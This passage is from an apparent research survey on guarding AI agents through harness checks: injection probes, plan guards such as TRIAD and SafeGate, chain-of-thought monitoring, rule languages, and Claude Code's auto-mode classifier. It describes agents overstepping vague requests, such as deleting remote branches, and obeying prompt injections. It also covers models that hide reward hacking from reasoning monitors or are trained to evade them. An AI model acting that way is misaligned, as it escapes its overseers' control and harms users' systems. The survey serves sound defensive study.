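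Zheng and colleagues also found that the harness should record the version number itself. When the guard relied on the number the model had written in its request, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe changes, because some models copied the number incorrectly. None did when the guard used the harness's own record.

These guards work because the check and the write happen as one step. When the software checked first and wrote afterwards, and another change occurred in between, 45.5% of actions were unsafe, the same share as with no check. A hook on inputs is the wrong place to catch stale information, because the information may still be correct when the agent reads it.

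Agents often retry an action after it is blocked. Small open models repeated the unsafe action after 48.2% of blocks when told only that the version had changed, and after 1.6% when told which condition had failed and what the current value was.

### Misread results

An agent can also receive a correct, current result and draw the wrong conclusion from it. *AgentTether* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a banking agent that has to deposit a $25 check and then close the account. It leaves out the amount, so the deposit fails. The agent mistakes this for a problem with the account information and keeps sending the same faulty request.

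AgentTether has a hook that runs after a tool returns and before the model reads the result. It looks for four signs of trouble:

- The agent has called the same tool with identical arguments before.
- Its latest action seems unrelated to the task. AgentTether applies the tightest threshold to destructive actions and asks a second model to confirm the riskiest cases.
- It has attempted a destructive action that the repair guidance didn't call for.
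- It has made several calls without taking a corrective step that it was supposed to take.

When AgentTether finds one of these and has good evidence for it, it appends a short correction to the tool result. Because corrections can also do harm, AgentTether spaces them out and stops adding them once the agent has completed the expected steps.

Zhao and colleagues tested it on 123 customer-service tasks that an agent had failed once, allowing three more attempts at each. Retrying alone fixed 43% of them. Giving the agent a diagnosis of the failed run at the start of the next attempt raised this to 60%, and adding the checks during the run raised it to 69%. Most of the extra gain came from banking, the domain with the longest tasks, where adding the checks fixed 13 tasks that the diagnosis alone did not but lost 3 that it did. Timing probably explains part of the benefit, since half of the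 agents that received the diagnosis only at the start had gone against it by their thirteenth tool call.

This is evidence that reminding an agent at the right moment helps, but only indirect evidence that a check can catch misread results. AgentTether has a list of expected steps because it has data from the agent's earlier failure at the same task. On a first attempt, repeated calls would be almost its only evidence of a problem. It detects a misreading from the agent's next actions, because the result is the same however the model interprets it.

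An input check's corrections reach the agent through tool results, which prompt injections also use. An agent that has learned to distrust instructions in tool results may ignore the corrections, and an injection probe could flag them. A harness that uses both the check and the probe therefore needs to mark its own messages in a way that an attacker can't copy.

### What an input check can decide alone

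An input check can flag an injection before the agent acts on it, but the agent may never act on it. In Kale and Vishwanath's main attack format, the agents carried out the attacker's task in only 9–30% of runs, depending on the model. Their probes learned to recognise that an agent had read an injection, not whether it would obey.

Suppose an agent reads 10,000 tool results, 100 of them contain an injection, and the agent would obey 20 of those. A probe that detects 95% of injections and flags 1% of harmless results will raise 194 alarms, 95 real and 99 false. Only about 19 of the alarms are for injections the agent would have obeyed. If the harness withheld every flagged result, the agent would lose information 175 times for no benefit. A warning does much less harm in those cases, which is a good reason for Anthropic to have chosen it, but it gives less protection in the other 19.

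Blocking makes sense when the agent can easily do without the text, for instance because another web page has the same information. A harness can also let the agent read a flagged result but require the user's approval afterwards for any message or upload to an outside address. A false alarm then has no effect unless the agent tries to send something. This approach works without predicting whether the agent will obey the text, but somebody has to decide in advance which actions are dangerous, and restricting messages and uploads would not stop an attacker who wants the agent to delete a local file.

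## What can be caught in the agent's plan and written reasoning?

The earliest sign that an agent will obey a planted instruction usually appears in the plan or reasoning it writes before its next tool call. An input check can't predict whether the agent will obey.

A plan is a commitment. The agent states what it will do so that a user or monitor can accept or reject it, for example "I will list the local branches, pick those with no commits since January and delete them". A monitor can then check the agent's later actions against the plan. Written reasoning, or chain of thought, is text the model generates while deciding how to act, and it doesn't commit the agent to anything. In the same example, it might include "forty branches on the server, most look abandoned". A monitor can use this reasoning only as evidence, and its value depends on how closely the text is connected to what the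 agent then does.

### TRIAD: proceed, update or refuse

Many guards can only allow or block an agent's plan, which works poorly against prompt injection because the user's task is legitimate and only part of the plan is contaminated. In *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested existing guards on Agent Security Bench, a set of simulated tasks with planted instructions. The guards detected 58.57% of the attacks on average, and when they detected one, the agent completed the user's task less than 2.31% of the time.

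Their alternative, TRIAD, adds a third answer:

1. The agent writes a plan for its next step, together with the tool call.
2. A guard model called Tri-Guard reads the user's task, the history, the plan, the call and the list of tools. It writes a short safety analysis and chooses "proceed", "update" or "refuse".
3. On "proceed", the harness runs the call.
4. On "update", the harness shows the analysis to the agent, which writes a new plan and call. These go back to step 2. If the agent uses up a fixed number of revisions, the run ends.
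5. On "refuse", the agent writes a refusal and the run ends without another tool call.

Averaged across four agents and two kinds of injection, TRIAD cut the attack success rate from 74.45% with no guard to 10.42% and raised the share of user tasks completed from 28.45% to 68.60%. The table covers only injections that arrive in tool results, and its figures are averages over the four agents. TS-Guard is an earlier guard model that rates the safety of each tool call.

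| Guard | Attacks that succeed | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 42% |
| TRIAD's loop with TS-Guard | 4% | 24% |
| TRIAD's loop with Tri-Guard | 8% | 73% |

TS-Guard stopped slightly more attacks, but the agents completed only a third as many tasks. An agent that learns what is wrong with its plan can often drop the bad part and carry on.

Weak agents strongly influence the averages. Without a guard, 99% of these attacks succeeded against Qwen3-32B. For GPT-5.1, the most resistant of the four, TRIAD reduced successful attacks from 27% to 11% and barely changed the share of tasks completed. On AgentHarm, a benchmark that includes openly harmful requests, GPT-5.1's combined score for helpfulness and safety fell slightly, from 80.3 to 79.7.

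Tri-Guard's feedback is also temporary. The harness keeps the revised plan and the injected text in the agent's history, but not the analysis that prompted the revision. The agent may therefore be misled by the same text on a later pass, and Tri-Guard has to catch it again. It is also unclear whether Tri-Guard would have helped in the branch run. Sun and colleagues trained it on harmless tasks, injected tasks and harmful requests, and an agent that oversteps a vague request in good faith fits none of these categories.

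### SafeGate: hazard templates and contracts

TRIAD's plans are one step long, but a robot's supervisor may want to judge the whole task before the robot moves. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) introduces SafeGate for this purpose. SafeGate receives a command such as "bring the hot coffee to my daughter" before a planner turns it into steps.

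A language model first looks for hazards in the task itself, in the surroundings and in what the system knows about the person. At each level it considers physical, psychological and operational hazards, and harm from the task's after-effects. It also lists missing facts, such as the daughter's age. SafeGate then matches each hazard to a template, written by people, that sets out how to prevent it. Finally, fixed rules make the decision, and the first one that applies wins:

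| Finding | Decision |
|---|---|
| A severe hazard that nothing can prevent | Reject |
| A severe hazard that may or may not be preventable | Ask the user |
| A hazard with no template | Hold until someone writes one |
| A critical fact is missing | Ask the user |
| A possible critical hazard that the model is unsure about | Ask the user |
| None of these | Authorise |

An order to throw a knife at somebody fails the first rule. The coffee order leads to a question about the daughter, and if she is an adult, SafeGate can authorise the task and compile the templates into a contract with three parts. Invariants must hold throughout, guards must hold before particular actions, and abort conditions stop the robot at once. In an illustrative contract for the coffee, the invariant is that the cup stays upright, the guard is that the robot lets go only once the daughter has hold of the cup, and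 the abort condition is that someone steps into the robot's path. A constraint solver checks the planner's steps against the contract, and a monitor enforces it as the robot moves.

Obi and colleagues tested SafeGate on 230 commands, 30 simulated household scenes and a physical robot. They compared it with language models alone and with earlier safety frameworks, including SELP, which checks plans against formal rules but assumes the command itself is safe. SafeGate accepted significantly fewer defective commands while accepting a high share of harmless ones.

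The fixed rules make the decision predictable, but a language model supplies the facts they work on. If the model misses that the coffee is hot, no rule applies and SafeGate authorises the task. Arkin's ethical governor had the same weakness, since it applied written rules to whatever data the robot's sensors produced.

### Steps that were not in the plan

A check on a whole plan can catch harm that is hard to see in single actions. Suppose an agent plans to export a customer table, compress it and upload it to a public site. Exporting and compressing are routine, so a monitor that checks one call at a time may not flag anything until the upload. The full plan includes the upload, so a monitor that checks the plan can reject it before the agent takes any action that would need to be undone.

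The approval covers only what the plan contains. In the branch run, a monitor would probably have accepted the plan "list the branches, choose the old ones, delete them and report back", because it doesn't mention the server.

An agent can also depart from a plan that was specific enough, because it reads a prompt injection or loses track. A check that runs only at the start will miss this.

TRIAD deals with both problems by checking again on every pass, but it loses the view of the steps ahead. SafeGate's contract keeps some of that view by turning one approval into conditions that apply to every later step, including steps nobody had thought of. For the branch run, the invariant "delete nothing on the server" would have been enough. It is hard to know which conditions to write down, though. SafeGate could take its hazard categories from safety standards for robots and machinery, but those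 standards don't cover branches on a server.

### What reasoning adds

Reasoning can reveal a purpose that the agent would leave out of a plan. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model writing that it will lie to the user to gain full control of the computer. *CoT Monitoring* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that GPT-4o, with a simple prompt, was very effective at detecting reward hacking by reading another model's reasoning. Reward hacking means earning the reward for a task without doing it as intended, for instance by writing a program that only returns the expected answers to the tests.

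Written reasoning can also leave out what mattered. *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (Anthropic, 2025) found that models' written reasoning is not always a faithful account of how they reached their answers. An incomplete account is still useful to a monitor if it contains enough to predict the behaviour the monitor is looking for.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, make this precise. Let *X* be the prompt, *Z* the reasoning, *O* the output or action, and *Y* the property of interest, such as whether the code cheats on its tests. Let *δ* be the gain in accuracy when an ideal monitor reads the prompt and the reasoning instead of the prompt alone. Then

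0 ≤ *δ* ≤ √(2*I*(*Y*; *Z* | *X*)).

The term under the root contains the conditional mutual information, which measures how much the reasoning reduces uncertainty about *Y* for someone who has already read the prompt. An ideal monitor never becomes less accurate by reading the reasoning, and the information in the reasoning limits how much more accurate it can become. If the reasoning carries 0.02 nats about the property (a nat is about 1.44 bits), accuracy rises by at most √0.04, or 20 percentage points. For a yes-or-no property, the gain can't exceed 50 points, because an ideal monitor that sees only the prompt is right at least half the time. The bound therefore adds nothing above 0.125 nats. It is most useful near zero, where it shows that uninformative reasoning can't help any monitor.

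Reasoning that the model really uses may still be useless to a monitor. Anwar and colleagues split the information it carries about the output into two parts:

*I*(*O*; *Z* | *X*) = *I*(*Y*; *Z* | *X*) + *I*(*O*; *Z* | *X*, *Y*).

Only the first part concerns the property. In the branch run, a paragraph working out how git formats dates would help predict the exact command, but it would not help a monitor decide whether the user had authorised a remote deletion.

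The bound compares reasoning with the prompt, not with the action. In this model *Y* depends only on the prompt and the output, so an ideal monitor that has already read the output learns nothing more about *Y* from the reasoning. A real monitor can learn more, because it may struggle to see that a 500-line patch games the tests but easily understand a sentence in the reasoning that states this. Reasoning also arrives before the action and may reveal an intention, which this model leaves out because an intention isn't a property of the output. *Learning to Be Monitored* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier coding experiments in which monitors with access to reasoning detected reward hacking better than monitors that read only actions and outputs.

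Anwar and colleagues trace a real monitor's shortfall to two errors. An information gap arises when the monitor can't interpret the reasoning well enough to predict the output. An elicitation error arises when the monitor would misjudge the output even if it knew the output in advance. They expect elicitation errors to account for most of the shortfall today, since current models are poor at hiding messages in their reasoning, while monitors often accept plausible excuses. Because such excuses could mislead a classifier, Anthropic withholds the agent's prose from the one that vetoes actions in Claude Code.

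### Models that compute more between words

In 2025 the reasoning of leading models was easy to read. Emmons and colleagues scored it for legibility (whether a person can follow the text) and coverage (whether it contains all the steps needed to reach the answer). Five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, scored between 95% and 100% on both. The scores cover only hard problems that the models solved, which probably required them to write the steps down. The test was also not designed for models that try to evade it.

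Newer models may need to write down less of their reasoning. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026) notes that OpenAI reported a substantial drop in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra compared with its earlier models. According to press reports repeated in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), Astra uses a technique called recurrent depth. A model with recurrent depth, also called a looped model, passes its internal numbers through the same layers several times before it produces each word, so it can do more of its calculation without writing anything down.

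Wang and colleagues tested whether looping makes reasoning harder to monitor. They gave small open models questions with the correct answer presented as the user's guess, then asked a monitor whether each model's reasoning showed that it had relied on the guess. In some runs, they prompted the model to hide this reliance. The table gives the monitorability scores from those runs for Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, which lets the tester choose the number of loops.

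| Questions | 4 loops | 8 loops |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9% | 41.8% |
| Science | 40.8% | 23.6% |
| Engineering | 54.4% | 43.6% |

Scores on the other five tasks showed no consistent decline. Wang and colleagues found that looped models were not systematically harder to monitor than ordinary models of similar size or depth. Extra loops can help a model hide a hint on some tasks when it is told to, but the design alone doesn't explain Astra's drop. Astra is also far more capable than its predecessors, and more capable models tend to be harder to monitor. Experiments on models with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters can't separate the effects of looping and capability in a model of Astra's size.

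Fu and colleagues prove that these scores are only upper bounds. A model sometimes reaches the right answer without using the hint, and the monitor may flag those answers too. Suppose a model is right in 80% of runs with the hint and 20% without it. Then of every 100 right answers it gives with the hint, at least 75 are due to the hint. If the monitor flags 60 of the 100, the usual score is 60/75, or 80%, which assumes that the hint caused every flagged answer. In the worst case, the model would have given 25 of the flagged answers anyway, and the score falls to 35/75, or 47%. Wang and colleagues report the upper figure, so on logic questions with eight loops the monitor may have caught fewer than 41.8% of the answers that the hint caused.

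### Training models to be easier to monitor

Developers can also train for monitorability. Fu and colleagues built pairs of prompts, with and without an added hint, fact or pressure to deceive, and used three methods to train models to describe the effect of the addition. In two of them, the model learned from a copy of itself that had extra guidance to explain how it used the addition. The third rewarded the model based on separate judgements of its reasoning and its answer. All three methods generally raised both the upper and the lower scores, with some exceptions. In one case, the upper score rose by 12.45 points while the lower one fell by 6.22, so a developer who tracked only the upper score, which is the usual metric, would have missed the drop.

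These methods need examples of what a monitor should look for. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Monitorability Is Trainable* by rewarding reasoning that makes the output easier to predict, whatever the output is. For each prompt, the model produces several pairs of reasoning and output. A pair scores well if its output is likely given its own reasoning and unlikely given the reasoning in the other pairs. A second term penalises the model for changing which outputs follow from a given piece of reasoning, to stop it from raising its score by inventing a private code. The training doesn't use a monitor, so the model has no particular one to learn to fool.

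Anwar and colleagues first used this to repair GPT-OSS-120B after it had been trained to shorten its reasoning. That training had lowered the model's monitorability on difficult science questions from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. The repair recovered 56.3% of the lost monitorability and kept 80.2% of the reduction in length.

They then tested a harder case, a small coding model they had trained to pass visible tests while evading a monitor of its reasoning.

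| Model | Hacks the monitor caught | Other solutions it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| After training to evade the monitor | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| After repair without the second term | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| After repair with the second term | 37.4% | 3.9% |

Rewarding the model for longer reasoning alone raised detection to only 3.9%, so length explains little of the gain. The full method makes the monitor usable again, but the monitor still misses more than 60% of the hacks. A developer would do better to avoid damaging the reasoning than to repair it afterward.

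### When training grades the reasoning

Written reasoning becomes less useful for catching cheating when a monitor's verdict is part of the reward. In the earlier paper by Anwar and colleagues, a model solved maths problems under a faulty grader that accepted any negative number as correct. A monitor read the model's reasoning for signs of cheating, and the model received a higher reward when the monitor found none. The model learned to write solutions that looked genuine and then give a negative number as its answer.

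Google measured a similar effect, reported in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) and quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). To estimate what happens when training acts directly on a model's written reasoning, Google looked for reward-hacking shortcuts in an existing small run that was not part of any production model. Over the course of training, shortcut language in the reasoning became 61% less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop.

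If the 26% reflects the number of shortcuts, every 100 at the start had become 126 by the end. A monitor that caught every shortcut the model mentioned would have caught 89 at the start and about 80 at the end. That drop is much smaller than the 61% suggests, because a shortcut is still detectable when the model discusses it in fewer words. Most of the harm came from the increase in shortcuts the model didn't mention, from 11 to about 46, which the monitor would have missed.

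A new automated system at OpenAI detected that some reinforcement learning runs had mistakenly graded the reasoning of released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and several smaller models. OpenAI's analyses showed no clear reduction in monitorability, but the company could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

The two results are compatible. Google measured how often one model mentioned its shortcuts, in a run where the pressure had a visible effect. OpenAI looked for a loss of monitorability in finished models, where the accidental grading may have been a small part of the training. OpenAI still expects that enough of this pressure would degrade monitorability, and it has kept its policy against grading reasoning. Together, the results suggest that a little accidental grading need not ruin a model's reasoning for monitoring, but nobody has established how much is safe.

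### Reading without rewarding

*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) explains why training can lead an agent to disguise violations in its written reasoning. Suppose breaking a rule earns an agent *G* extra points, and an imperfect monitor catches a share *q* of violations and deducts *P* points for each one it catches. Breaking the rule raises the agent's average score whenever *G* is greater than *qP*. With *G* = 10, *P* = 20 and *q* = 0.6, a violation loses 2 points on average, so training should discourage it. But if the monitor relies on the agent's reasoning, the agent can also lower *q* by making that reasoning look more innocent. Once *q* falls below 0.5, violations raise the average score again, and further training makes the agent better at evading the monitor.

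A hook that only reads reasoning creates no such pressure. It can log what it finds, alert someone or veto the next tool call without changing the model's weights. The pressure appears when developers train on the results. If they reward completed tasks, a veto that makes a run fail acts as a penalty. If they discard flagged runs and train on the rest, they favour reasoning that the monitor didn't flag. To protect the hook, developers have to keep its verdicts from affecting the rewards or the selection of training data.

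That precaution may not be enough. Baum argues that rewarding results can favour self-serving reasoning even when nobody grades the reasoning. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes a case that came from an ordinary training setting, a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Models trained with that penalty learned to cheat while their reasoning described an honest attempt to solve the problem.

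Developers can't tell whether a reasoning monitor is becoming less useful by counting its alarms, because the count falls both when a model stops cheating and when it stops mentioning that it cheats. Brodsky (2026) reports in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong. Developers need a second way to identify cheating, such as tests that the model never sees, so that they can measure what share of the known cases its reasoning mentions. If that share falls from one version of the model to the next, the monitor is becoming less useful.

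## What can a check on each action catch?

A model that has learned to leave a shortcut out of its written reasoning still has to issue a tool call to take it. The harness holds that call before running it, so a monitor can read the exact tool and arguments in time to block it. An input check runs before the agent has chosen an action, and a check on the result runs after the action has taken effect. This is why the hook just before a tool call is the most used.

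The monitor at this hook can be a line of code that matches dangerous commands or a model that infers what the user wanted. Code runs in milliseconds and gives the same answer every time, so it is worth testing how much it can catch before adding a model.

### Rules with a trigger, a check and an enforcement

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, describe a small language for writing such rules. A trigger names the event that activates the rule, a check lists conditions, and an enforcement sets what happens if all the conditions are true. This rule covers an agent with access to a bank account:

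```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". When the agent is about to transfer money to someone outside the family, the harness pauses and asks the user to confirm. Other enforcements stop the run, carry out a fixed action or send the model back to reconsider.

Wang and colleagues tested the language on a household robot agent that received instructions such as filling a mug with water and pouring it onto a laptop. Before the robot pours anything, one rule checks the target against a list of things that are allowed to get wet, such as houseplants. That rule alone prevented 96 hazardous cases. With the rules in place, the agent carried out no dangerous instructions in any of the ten categories, compared with up to 79% in a category without them. The share of safe tasks it completed fell from 58.62%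 to 54.26%.

In one test, 25 rules flagged 333 (79%) of a coding agent's 422 attempts to run code in response to risky prompts. The share rises to 91% when two categories are excluded because the agent's code did not contain the expected flaw. About one in six of the flagged programs was found to be harmless on inspection. Evaluating the rules' conditions took around 3 milliseconds, in runs that lasted 25 seconds on average.

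These results show that rules can express known hazards. They provide little evidence of how well rules catch unlisted hazards, because Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from the benchmark's own descriptions of the risks. When they had OpenAI's o1 write rules from a few examples, those rules caught 87% of the risky code in new cases, but some were too narrow and others too broad. One covered only the configuration files named in its examples, and another banned all pouring, including watering a plant.

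A rule could have caught the branch deletion by asking the user before running any shell command that deletes a remote branch. But the rule's author would have to think of every way to write such a command. Both `git push origin --delete old-work` and `git push origin :old-work` delete a remote branch, and the second doesn't contain the word "delete".

### Is the action valid as written?

Other deterministic checks need no list of hazards, because they test only whether an action is well formed. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, built one for shell commands:

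1. The shell's own parser checks the syntax without running the command.
2. A lookup confirms that the program exists on the machine.
3. The verifier compares each option with a list taken from the program's help text.

Althoubi tested it on 9,930 commands for 482 tools, four-fifths of them deliberately broken.

| Checks | Invalid commands caught | Valid commands flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax and program name | 50.0% | 0% |
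| All three | 95.8% | 10.0% |
| All three, ignoring the most ambiguous options | 95.8% | 7.0% |

The first two checks caught exactly 50% of the errors because the benchmark has equal numbers of four kinds of error, and these checks always catch two of them. Every false alarm came from the third check, when the help text didn't yield an option that the program accepts. Althoubi therefore recommends blocking actions that fail either of the first two checks and only warning about those that fail the third.

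The errors a check can catch in a file edit depend on how the agent specifies the change. Suppose an agent asks to replace lines 40 to 52, but someone has added a line near the top of the file since the agent read it. The tool overwrites the wrong lines and reports success. In Althoubi's tests, a shift of one line caused edits by line number to corrupt 99.1% of files. Edits that quoted the exact text to be replaced never landed in the wrong place, provided the tool refused ambiguous matches, because the tool returned an error when the quoted text no longer matched. A developer can prevent most of this damage by choosing a tool format that includes the old text.

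Althoubi broke the commands and edits artificially, and the only sample from a real model, 42 commands and 9 edits, contained no errors. The benchmark therefore doesn't show how often agents make these mistakes. The checks also can't detect valid actions that are harmful or that the user didn't want. The command that deleted fourteen branches would have passed all three checks, since its syntax was correct, git was installed and the option was real.

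### Auto mode's three tiers

Claude Code's auto mode uses a model to judge what the user wanted. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it is now the built-in starting mode for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan. Anthropic sorts tool calls into three tiers so that most of them don't need the model:

1. Tools that can't change anything, such as reading and searching files, run at once. So do calls that match the user's own allow rules. Auto mode suspends any rule broad enough to permit arbitrary code, such as one that allows every Python command, because it would let the most dangerous calls skip the classifier.
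2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run at once, since the user can review them through version control.
3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

The classifier first compares the action with more than twenty block rules, which cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting unknown code or services, and bypassing review or affecting other people's work. It then looks for an exception, such as installing a package that the project already lists, and finally checks whether the user authorised the action. Its instructions are to judge an action by its real effect instead of its wording, so if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier has to evaluate the script. This partly addresses shell commands that contain a whole program, although it relies on the model to interpret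 the program correctly.

### A fast filter, then slower reasoning

The classifier works in two stages. The first answers yes or no without reasoning, under an instruction to block when in doubt. If it allows the action, the harness runs it. Otherwise, the second stage reasons step by step about the same input before deciding. It can reuse most of the first stage's computation because only the final instruction differs.

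In March 2026, Anthropic published results for three sets of actions: 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

| | False positives, real calls | Misses, overeager actions | Misses, synthetic leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

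The second stage can only release actions that the first stage has flagged, so it cannot catch anything the first stage missed. On these figures, it released about 95% of the false alarms, but also about 11% of the overeager actions and 4% of the leaks that the first stage had caught.

The 17% is the most relevant figure for a case like the branch deletion, and the least certain. With only 52 cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. Anthropic took the cases from sessions where an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later, so the set omits any that nobody noticed. Anthropic considers auto mode a large improvement on running with no checks, but not a replacement for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

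### What the classifier reads

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's prose or the tool results, which could mislead it. When Anthropic added the prose and tool results, the classifier did worse on the overeager cases, perhaps because a longer transcript is harder to read and gives the agent's own account of events more influence. Of the versions tested, the one that read only tool calls had the fewest misses, but it blocked things the user had plainly asked for, because a requested deletion and an unrequested one can be the same command.

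If a user types "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job abc123, a classifier that doesn't see tool results can't determine whether the agent got that ID from a query or made it up.

When an agent delegates part of its task to a second agent, its instruction takes the place of the user's message, so whatever the first agent requests appears authorised. Anthropic therefore runs the classifier on the instruction at the moment of delegation, while the user's real request is still available for comparison.

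### Most misses were mistakes about consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the dangerous action, such as a deletion or a force-push (a command that overwrites the shared history of a repository), but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) without mentioning a force-push. In other cases, the classifier treated the user's approval of one action as permission for a similar one later. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewriting the instructions, but every rewrite did more harm than good.

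*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that much of the difficulty in checking actions comes from requests that don't fully state what the agent may do. The researchers gave Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code 128 operations tasks with deliberately incomplete instructions. In one, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The answer key permits deleting only the user's own files, but the request doesn't mention ownership. Claude Code's checker approved 54% of the actions that fell outside the permitted scope, Codex's approved 93%, and Qwen Code's approved 80%.

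Of the 143 such actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in any earlier tool output, so no monitor could have inferred those rules. At most, it could have recognised that the request was ambiguous and had the agent ask for clarification. These rates are therefore not comparable with Anthropic's 17%, which came from real sessions.

Yang and colleagues then showed the checkers the same actions, but added a sentence to each request stating whose objects the agent could change and where.

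| Checker | Misses, original request | Misses, scope stated | False positives, original request | False positives, scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

A stricter monitor normally misses less but raises more false alarms. Here both kinds of error fell, which suggests that the checkers had lacked information and were not simply set at the wrong level of caution. The samples are small, especially for Claude Code, whose checker missed 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions in three runs with the original requests. Yang and colleagues also took the added sentences from the answer key, and real users would probably write less complete ones.

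Using a more capable model as the checker didn't solve the problem. Codex and Qwen Code missed at least as many actions as before. Claude Code's misses dropped from 10 to 1 with Claude Opus 5.5, but only because that model refused to answer at the second stage and the harness treats a refusal as a block. Blocks on legitimate actions in a separate set of 224 rose from 23 to 134.

The same experiments qualify Anthropic's decision to leave out tool results. Yang and colleagues ran one checking procedure with several models and found that adding tool results to the original requests did not reduce misses, which were 58% without them and 62% with them. When the scope was explicit, adding tool results cut misses from 9% to 2%. The effect was largest when the agent cancelled a job by its number, because the owner's name appeared only in an earlier result. Tool results therefore help a checker that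 has a clear limit to compare them with. The checkers' inputs contained no injected text, so the experiment doesn't measure how much adding tool results would weaken security.

Even a clear limit works only if the checker enforces it. Codex's checker rates how well the user authorised an action and how risky it is. In one run where the scope was stated, it rated 30 actions low for authorisation and medium for risk, but approved 16 of them, usually because the effect seemed small or reversible.

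Stating the scope helped the agents even more than it helped the checkers. When all three agents repeated the tasks with the added sentence, none proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. This supports storing a confirmed goal, such as "remove old local branches", before the agent starts, if someone makes it specific enough.

Anthropic has since changed auto mode so that it depends less on judging whether the user consented. The classifier now blocks some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service, even if the user asked for them. To proceed, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. The harness also looks up some facts itself, including whether a repository is public and whether a git command would discard unsaved work. After Anthropic added this kind of context in response to tests by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, the miss rate on a set of synthetic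 attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

### Why a refusal goes back to the agent

Auto mode returns the reason for a refusal and lets the agent continue, mainly to make false positives tolerable. Even at a false positive rate of 0.4%, a session with 200 harmless calls has about a 55% chance of at least one wrong block, if errors are independent. Because the agent can retry, a wrong block usually adds one pass instead of ending the session.

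A reason also makes the retry more likely to be safe, as Zheng and colleagues found with stale data.

The disadvantage is that an agent set on a harmful result gets more than one attempt. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of passing the classifier, at least one of three attempts would pass 43% of the time. Real attempts at the same result probably resemble one another, which would lower that figure, but retries still need a limit. Auto mode has a limit of three blocks in a row, and its separate limit of twenty in total covers an agent that makes acceptable calls between attempts.

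### Does feedback beat plain blocking?

Two benchmarks test guards that return feedback to the agent. One of them, *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026), checks each tool call for invalid arguments, skipped tools and irrelevant calls before it runs. The agent gets two chances to correct itself before the harness blocks the call and alerts a person. Without the checks, Claude Opus 4.5 failed 151 of 580 simulated office and customer-service tasks. With them, it completed 30 of those 151 and failed only 2 of the 429 it had previously passed.

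Blocking alone could hardly have produced those 30 successes, because nearly half of the agent's failures involved leaving out a necessary call, and blocking another call doesn't supply the missing one. But Naik and colleagues compared the checks only with safety instructions in the system prompt, and most of the errors were ordinary mistakes in using tools. The result is good evidence that feedback improves reliability, but weaker evidence that it prevents harm.

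Feedback achieved much less on a benchmark about harm. *OSGUARD* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) adapted 45 desktop tasks so that the quick way to finish would damage something. In one, the user asks the agent to clear the YouTube entries from the browser history, which also contains entries the agent should keep. A guard model reviewed each action, explained any refusal and allowed two retries.

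| | Without the guard | With the guard |
|---|---|---|
| Completed safely | 62.2% | 62.2% |
| Completed unsafely | 37.8% | 33.3% |
| Stopped after retries | – | 4.4% |

The guard turned one unsafe run into a safe one. It also stopped one unsafe run and one that would have been safe. Its weak point was detection, because an agent receives feedback only when the guard flags a problem. The guard correctly classified 79.9% of single actions across the whole benchmark, but only 50% of those from the adapted tasks.

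Neither benchmark includes a guard that blocks without giving feedback. *ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a direct comparison. It tests the guard model TS-Guard in two systems, one that ends the run when it detects an attack and one that returns its analysis to the agent. Sun and colleagues later tested the same guard model in TRIAD's loop. The table gives the *ToolSafe* results on AgentDojo.

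| Agent | Measure | No guard | Guard ends the run | Guard returns feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Attacks that succeed | 56% | 1% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | User tasks completed | 27% | 21% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Attacks that succeed | 18% | 1% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | User tasks completed | 43% | 36% | 43% |

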